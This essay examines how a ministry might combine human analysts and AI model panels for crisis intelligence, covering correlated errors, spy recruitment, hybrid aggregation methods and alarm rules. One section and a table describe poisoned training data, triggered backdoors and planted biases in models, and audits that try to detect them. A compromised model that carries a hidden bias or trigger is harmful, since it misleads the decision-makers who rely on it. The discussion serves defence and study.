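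The danger of losing access is greatest for America's allies. Washington has little reason to cut off its own analysts, but an ally's analysts are foreign nationals, whom the order was designed to cover. If an allied ministry relied on a panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini, the US government could restrict all three, even though they come from different developers. If Washington opposed the ally's mobilisation, the ministry might also wonder whether its access would last. The government had not published the June order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so an ally could not have studied it to prepare for another. The ministry could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own servers or by using the six analysts.

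### Ana Montes

Human analysts don't depend on an AI supplier, but an adversary can recruit them. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Cuban intelligence had approached her through a fellow student who knew she opposed American policy in Central America, and she took almost no money for her work. She became the agency's leading analyst on Cuba. For years she gave the Cubans American secrets while briefing senior US officials and helping shape what they read about Cuba.

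She passed a lie-detector test in 1994. In 1996 a colleague reported suspicions about her, but an investigator interviewed her and found nothing to act on. He returned to the case in 2000, after learning that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, sixteen years after she joined. She pleaded guilty and served about 21 years in prison.

Scoring her assessments for accuracy would probably not have exposed her. She contributed to a 1998 Pentagon report that found Cuba posed no significant military threat to the United States. Other agencies helped prepare the report, and it may well have been right, since Cuba's forces had declined sharply after Soviet support ended. When a spy's judgements are usually sound, people are more likely to believe her on the one question that matters to her handlers.

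The neighbour could try to recruit any member of a team of six. If each had a 1% chance of working for the neighbour, the chance that at least one did would be almost 6%. Requiring each analyst to write down a probability before the discussion limits the damage, because a single recruit controls only one of the six numbers. This rule would help less if the recruit were the acknowledged expert, as Montes was, and the others changed their numbers after hearing the expert's view.

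### Pressure, and sources that everyone reads

Pressure from a superior can push all six analysts in the same direction at once, though it is not strictly compromise, because the superior is not an adversary. In 2015 analysts at US Central Command complained that their superiors were making reports on the war against Islamic State too optimistic. A House Republican task force agreed with them in 2016, but in 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general found no deliberate falsification.

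A minister could bias a panel of AI models more easily than a team of human analysts, by adding one sentence to the instructions that all the models receive. The Central Command dispute became public because analysts objected. The models couldn't do that, so only the staff who run the panel could report the change.

An adversary can deceive analysts through shared sources without recruiting any of them or relying on a superior to bully them. In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and revealed that nearly all the Cubans the CIA had recruited as agents were working for Havana. An American analyst who had never met Montes could still have been reading reports that Cuba controlled. A language model given the same reports would have done no better. Several agencies similarly made the same mistakes about Iraq in 2002.

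### How each kind of compromise comes to light

| Kind of compromise | What might reveal it | How it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| False material on the web | Answers change with the language of the question | The claim has spread to every language |
| Poisoned training data | Questions on subjects the adversary cares about | A backdoor needs a trigger that staff don't know |
| Trait inherited from another model | Two families share an odd preference | Nobody thinks to ask about it |
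| Tampering by a host or contractor | The same model answers differently on another host | Answers vary from run to run anyway |
| Recruited analyst | Colleagues' suspicions, defectors, intercepted messages | The analyst's work is good |
| Pressure from superiors | The final report differs from the sealed original | Analysts soften the original themselves |

Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on models with a planted bias towards Reagan. Asking the models directly about their preferences raised suspicion every time, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions worked much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger. Detection is even harder because an attacker can poison training data and exploit it years later, as Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* points out.

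In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, former national security officers O'Neil, Lawler and Mears apply the habits of running human agents to models. They would retest a model after every update and stop using a source once they had reason to think someone had compromised it, even without proof.

Once a compromise is discovered, the damage is easier to trace in a model than in an analyst's work. Staff who find a trigger can rerun old files on a saved copy of the model, with and without the trigger, and see which past assessments it changed. Nobody could do the same with Montes's sixteen years of work. But a poisoned model affects every desk that uses it, not just one as a recruited analyst does.

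### Which pair shares least

Nobody has measured how exposed each pairing is to a shared cause of failure, so any ranking is a judgement. Two models from rival developers share much of their training text, possibly some earlier model that both derive from, often a host or contractor, and in many cases a government that can restrict both. Two human teams in one ministry share superiors, training and sources. The analysts and a model share the file, any commentary that both read, and the ministry that runs them. This list is shorter, and the ministry controls most of what is on it.

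Suppose, again with invented figures, that each channel has a 5% risk of being compromised. If common causes account for two-fifths of that risk for two models, both models would be compromised 2.1% of the time. If common causes account for only a tenth of the risk for a model and the six analysts, both would be compromised 0.7% of the time. Even if the analysts were twice as likely to be compromised as the model, with the same risk from common causes, the chance of both being compromised would be only 0.9%.

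But the chance that exactly one channel is compromised would then be 13% for the mixed pair, compared with 6% for the two models. Using the analysts would make the leaders much harder to deceive but easier to delay. Someone who assembles the file for both channels could remove that protection against deception by leaving out the fuel trucks, so recruiting that person would be more useful to an adversary than recruiting any of the six.

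## Combining people and models without losing independence

A ministry that pairs the six analysts with a model is already using a hybrid approach. Several organisations recommend combining people with AI, but they don't all mean the same arrangement.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". The company would lose business if AI alone were enough. Superforecasters still led ForecastBench at the time, but AI systems have since caught up. If anything, this strengthens the case for combining the two, because combining them helps most when they are about equally accurate.

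David Bray makes a more detailed proposal in the Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*. A standing team of people and AI systems would examine every American technology policy before it took effect, looking for ways adversaries could exploit it. Bray's examples include China's restrictions on gallium and germanium exports after the United States limited chip sales. The AI would analyze supply chains and possible responses, while the people would judge the diplomacy and look for anything the AI had missed. The plan is for reviewing export controls without a two-day deadline, and the people would work with the AI's output throughout.

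Bray's team would therefore be a single channel, however many people and models it contained, whereas a hybrid needs at least two.

### When analysts consult a model as they work

If people forecast better with a model's help, keeping the two apart sacrifices some accuracy. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult an assistant throughout. One assistant gave advice in the style of a superforecaster, and another was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates. People with either assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no numerical predictions. One unusual question had a large effect on these figures, and without it the superforecaster-style assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

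The researchers also checked whether the assistants made people's forecasts more alike, and found no consistent sign of it. That is evidence against strict separation, but a ministry needs to know whether the assistants move its analysts toward the model's answer. Six analysts could disagree with one another as much as before while their average moved toward that answer, which would make them a poorer check on the model.

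Other studies found that people gain much less from a model than they could. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

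*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) suggests how people could waste such good advice. In this pilot study, students and residents of Berkeley, California, forecast questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecast. Ming then grouped the 42 people who had an AI model by how they had used it.

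| Forecaster | People | Squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 0.035 |
| Argued back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Had no model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Used the model to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |

So 33 of the 42 either deferred to the model or used it to confirm what they already thought. The people who deferred did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071, so they can't simply have copied the model's answers. Those who used it to confirm a guess did worse than people with no model, and worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

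The two groups had only nine people each, teammates influenced one another, and Ming defined the styles after watching people work. The people who argued with the model also scored much higher on intellectual humility and curiosity, so their style may not have caused their accuracy. Still, the pilot gives a ministry a reason to choose curious people for its main team, which uses a model.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) found a related problem, which they call a "dominance trap", in seven clinical datasets. Clinicians could become less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when it was much more accurate than they were. As models improve, analysts who consult them may therefore catch fewer of the errors that remain.

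### Counting the same evidence twice

Even an analyst who thinks hard about a model's answer can misjudge how much it adds. Suppose an analyst first thinks an attack and an exercise are equally likely. The message about the trains is four times as likely to turn up before an exercise as before an attack, so the analyst now puts the chance of an exercise at 80%. The model was given the same message and also answers 80%. If the analyst treats that answer as separate evidence, the odds of an exercise rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or a 94% chance, even though there is no new information about the neighbour.

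Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of this mistake, known as correlation neglect. In their model, advice from an AI helps only if the new information in it outweighs the damage from double counting. The result depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- With little overlap, the advice helps.
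- With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person less accurate, so it is better to withhold it until the AI improves.
- With high overlap, advising the person is never the best choice. The person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong.

This is a theory, though earlier experiments had shown that people do neglect correlation. It also assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap, because if they did, more information could not hurt them.

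In the border case, the analysts and the models read the same file, so the overlap is high. Sealing their reports stops the analysts from double counting, but leaders who open both reports could still count the same evidence twice. Each report should therefore list the items on which its conclusion depends. If both depend on the intercept, an official can tell the leaders that the reports are two readings of the same evidence.

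### Thousands of physicians and five models

The best evidence for combining separate human and model judgements comes from medicine. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from Human Dx, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians, more than half of them still in training, had contributed 40,762 diagnoses. The researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 to list the five most likely diagnoses for each case in order.

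To pool the answers, the researchers first used software to match each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same answer. They then gave one point to the first diagnosis on each list, half a point to the second, a third to the third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight for the past accuracy of the list's source and added up the results for each diagnosis. They learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. All physicians shared one weight, because many had diagnosed too few cases to have their own.

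The same method could rank explanations for the fuel trucks. Suppose one model lists an exercise first and a bluff second, another lists a routine resupply first and a bluff second, and the analysts list a bluff first. With equal weights, the bluff gets two points and the other two explanations get one each, so the bluff ranks first even though neither model put it first.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models together beat 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician still improved the accuracy of every model and of the group of five. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little. Mixed groups did best in this study, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison of human-only, multi-model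 and mixed groups on the same questions.

They did best because people and models missed different cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55% to 65% of the time. When both were wrong, a model and a physician were also less likely than two models to put the same wrong diagnosis first.

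The physicians' and models' errors still overlapped. An individual physician listed the correct diagnosis about 51% of the time across all cases, but noticeably less often on cases that a model had missed. The models were also less useful as a backup to a group than to an individual. When a group of five physicians missed the diagnosis, a model listed it only 17% to 32% of the time.

The physicians benefited from answering a question with many possible wrong answers. The vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two diagnosticians who are wrong will often name different disorders, while those who are right will name the same one. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. Pooling is therefore more promising for open questions such as "what are the fuel trucks for?" than for yes-or-no questions such as "will the neighbour attack?"

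There are other reasons to expect a smaller benefit at the border. The cases were text only, and the platform's editors chose them partly for their teaching value. The researchers regard the improvement as the most that hospitals could expect. Thousands of physicians took part, whereas the six analysts work for one ministry and may have trained together.

The age of the models is a bigger concern, because current models are far better than these five, and in this study a physician helped the best model least. A physician would still improve a panel of today's models only if the benefit of their independence outweighed any loss in accuracy, and these data can't show whether it would.

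### The hybrid confirmation tree

Zöller's method needs past cases to set its weights. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler method without weights. A person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers the question without seeing either response, and that answer is final.

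This always gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and a machine, but it uses the second person only when that vote could matter. If each person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, then:

accuracy = h² + 2 × h × (1 − h) × m

The first term covers cases where both people would be right, so the machine can't change the outcome. The second covers cases where only one would be right, so the machine's answer decides the outcome.

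A majority vote of three people has the same formula with *h* in place of *m*, so the tree is more accurate than the vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a person. The tree is also more accurate than the machine alone as long as *m* is below h² / (h² + (1 − h)²). If people are right 70% of the time, the tree beats both the vote and the machine when the machine is right between 70% and about 84% of the time. If people are right 80% of the time, the range is 80% to 94%.

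Correlation shrinks that range. Berger and colleagues measured correlation with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Their formulas give the following results for people who are right 70% of the time and a machine that is right 75% of the time.

| Kappa between two people | Kappa between person and machine | Majority of three people | Tree | Machine alone |
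|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.4% | 80.5% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 73.0% | 74.4% | 75% |

In the middle row, people resemble one another more than they resemble the machine, and the tree does only slightly better than the machine. In the last row, the tree does worse than the machine.

The researchers then applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, faked videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In all six, it was more accurate than the majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree every time. The two forecasting datasets are the closest to crisis analysis, but their human forecasters were members of the public, and one of the two machines was a statistical model.

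Leaders who wanted only the most accurate answer would therefore have done better to follow the machine. The case for the tree is stronger where a government requires a person to approve every decision, because this is usually done by showing a person the machine's advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with that approach on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by about 4.5 points overall. The difference came from the roughly one-third of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed.

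| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person shown the AI's advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | Switched to its answer 34% of the time | Agreed with it 71% of the time |
| The AI was wrong | Kept their own correct answer 80% of the time | Rejected its answer 47% of the time |

People who had already decided on an answer mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so a method whose answers matched the AI's more often did better overall.

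This is a problem for anyone who wants a second opinion mainly to catch the model's errors. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the AI's advice, and 17 points less accurate than people who worked alone. The second person often got these cases wrong too, and the tree then rejected the first person's correct answer. If the message about the trains was planted, the tree could discard the only correct assessment of it.

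The tree also needs people who can do the task. When the AI explained its advice, the tree was still better in 11 of 16 comparisons and about equal in two. It did worse in the other three, which all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task unaided people got right only 51% of the time. A ministry should not use its analysts to break ties if they judge the neighbour's intentions little better than chance.

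### Three designs for the border crisis

These methods suggest three ways to organise the six analysts and two models. In each, the analysts and models all start from the same file at the same time.

| Design | While they work | When the answers are in | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecasts | Each analyst and each model gives a probability of attack without seeing the others' | An official combines the numbers and gives the leaders the result, with the separate forecasts attached | The combined number falls somewhere in the middle |
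| Sealed reports | The analysts write one report and each model another, with a probability, reasons and the evidence it depends on | An official opens the reports together and gives the leaders the originals and a comparison | The official traces the difference to a source or an assumption, and sends someone to check it |
| Human tie-break | Three analysts and one model separately answer "attack" or "exercise", and the other three analysts do the same out of their sight | An official compares the first group's answer with the model's | The second group's answer decides |

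Pooling is the quickest method, but the ministry has to choose the weights before anyone answers. Suppose six analysts average 65% and two models forecast 25% and 30%. Weighting all eight forecasts equally gives 56%, while averaging each group first and then averaging the two results gives 46%. An official who chose the method after seeing the forecasts could decide which side of 50% the answer fell on. Either figure also suggests mild uncertainty, although the analysts and models disagree sharply. Attaching the separate forecasts would show this disagreement, but only to leaders who read them.

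Sealed reports keep that disagreement visible. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a similar method in a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a model each assessed a case, and the model then wrote a synthesis showing where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 82% of the time when they gave their own assessment first and 85% when the model went first, compared with 75% for clinicians using their usual tools. The difference between the first two results was not statistically significant, so there was no clear evidence that committing to an answer before seeing the model's made clinicians less accurate. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either result.

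In the border case, a person from outside both channels should write the comparison, because a model on the panel would be assessing its own report. Once the analysts have read the models' reasoning at the opening, they can't give an independent opinion on the next question in the same crisis. The ministry could keep two of the six analysts away from the opening so that they can assess the next satellite image independently.

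In most uses of the tie-break, the second person starts only after a disagreement, which saves labour. In a two-day crisis the second group has to start at once, so the ministry loses that saving. It should put its best forecasters in that group, since *Beyond AI advice* found that the tie-break gained most when the second person was a strong performer. The design also discards information by reducing each answer to yes or no, so the first group and the model count as disagreeing if they put the chance of attack at 51% and 49%, but as agreeing if they put it at 51% and 95%.

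Sealed reports suit the border crisis best, because the leaders most need to know why the main team might be wrong, and two days is enough time to check a source. Pooling would suit the weekly forecasts that the ministry uses to test its channels. The tie-break would suit large numbers of small factual questions, such as whether each of several hundred images shows fuel trucks.

### How much agreement to require

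Under any of these designs, the leaders still need a rule for when to act. Suppose they have two channels whose errors are independent, and each raises a false alarm in 10% of exercises and misses 10% of attacks. If both channels must agree to raise an alarm, false alarms fall to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of exercises. But the leaders then detect only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attacks and miss the other 19%.

Now suppose the errors correlate at 0.39, the average that Kohli found among nine models. The chance that both are wrong rises by 0.39 × 0.09, or about 3.5 percentage points, and so does the chance that both are right.

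| Rule | False alarms, independent | Misses, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.39 | Misses, correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 1% | 19% | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| Either is enough | 19% | 1% | 15.5% | 4.5% |

The more correlated the channels are, the more both rules perform like a single channel. The rule requiring agreement then prevents fewer false alarms than the leaders might expect, but it also misses fewer attacks.

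Each rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so neither is better in general. Suppose one build-up in ten ends in an attack. Over 2,000 build-ups with correlated channels, requiring both channels to agree would produce 81 false alarms and 31 missed attacks. Letting either channel raise the alarm would produce 279 false alarms and 9 missed attacks. The second rule catches 22 more attacks but adds 198 false alarms, or nine for each additional attack caught. It is the better choice for leaders who think missing an attack is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

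With these error rates, that figure of nine depends on how often build-ups end in attacks, not on correlation. If half of them did, the second rule would be better whenever a miss was worse than a false alarm. Campagner and colleagues make the same point about diagnosis. Requiring a person and an AI to agree can improve accuracy when a disease is rare, and accepting a positive finding from either can improve it when the disease is common.

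Acting on a false alarm at the border could start a war, whereas a hospital can usually follow one with another test. The leaders may therefore want different rules for different steps. A warning from either channel could be enough to recall soldiers from leave and fly more reconnaissance, while mobilisation would require warnings from both. Since an adversary could block mobilisation by swaying one channel, the rule also needs a time limit, after which the leaders decide for themselves.

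The confirmation tree allows finer adjustment, because staff can choose how high a model's probability must be before it counts as "attack". If the threshold is so low that every probability counts as "attack", the tree's result is "exercise" only when both groups of analysts expect an exercise. If it is so high that none does, the result is "attack" only when both groups expect an attack. Thresholds in between give a range of compromises that a vote among people can't match.

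### Two objections to a hybrid

A hybrid costs more than a panel of models because the ministry has to pay analysts all year. The confirmation tree is cheaper than a vote of three people but more expensive than one person with an AI adviser, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets. The extra accuracy may not be worth the money for routine questions, but six salaries are small compared with the damage a mistake about mobilising an army would do. The ministry can limit the expense by using the analysts only for such questions.

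The other objection is that leaders with two reports will pick the one they like. If the reports disagree, a minister who wants to mobilise can cite the one that predicts an attack, and a minister who wants to wait can cite the other. In effect, the first minister requires only one channel to predict an attack and the second requires both, but they chose these rules after seeing the reports. With the correlated channels above, the first minister would be ready to mobilise against 15.5% of exercises, compared with 10% with only one report.

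Leaders can guard against this by writing down their rule before the official opens the reports, and recording a reason if they break it. A pooled forecast gives them less to choose from but hides disagreement they may need to investigate. These steps can't force a minister to change course. Israeli officials dismissed warnings in 2023 without needing a rival report to cite. But if the ministry keeps the sealed originals, a later inquiry can find out which warning the minister set aside and the reason given at the time.
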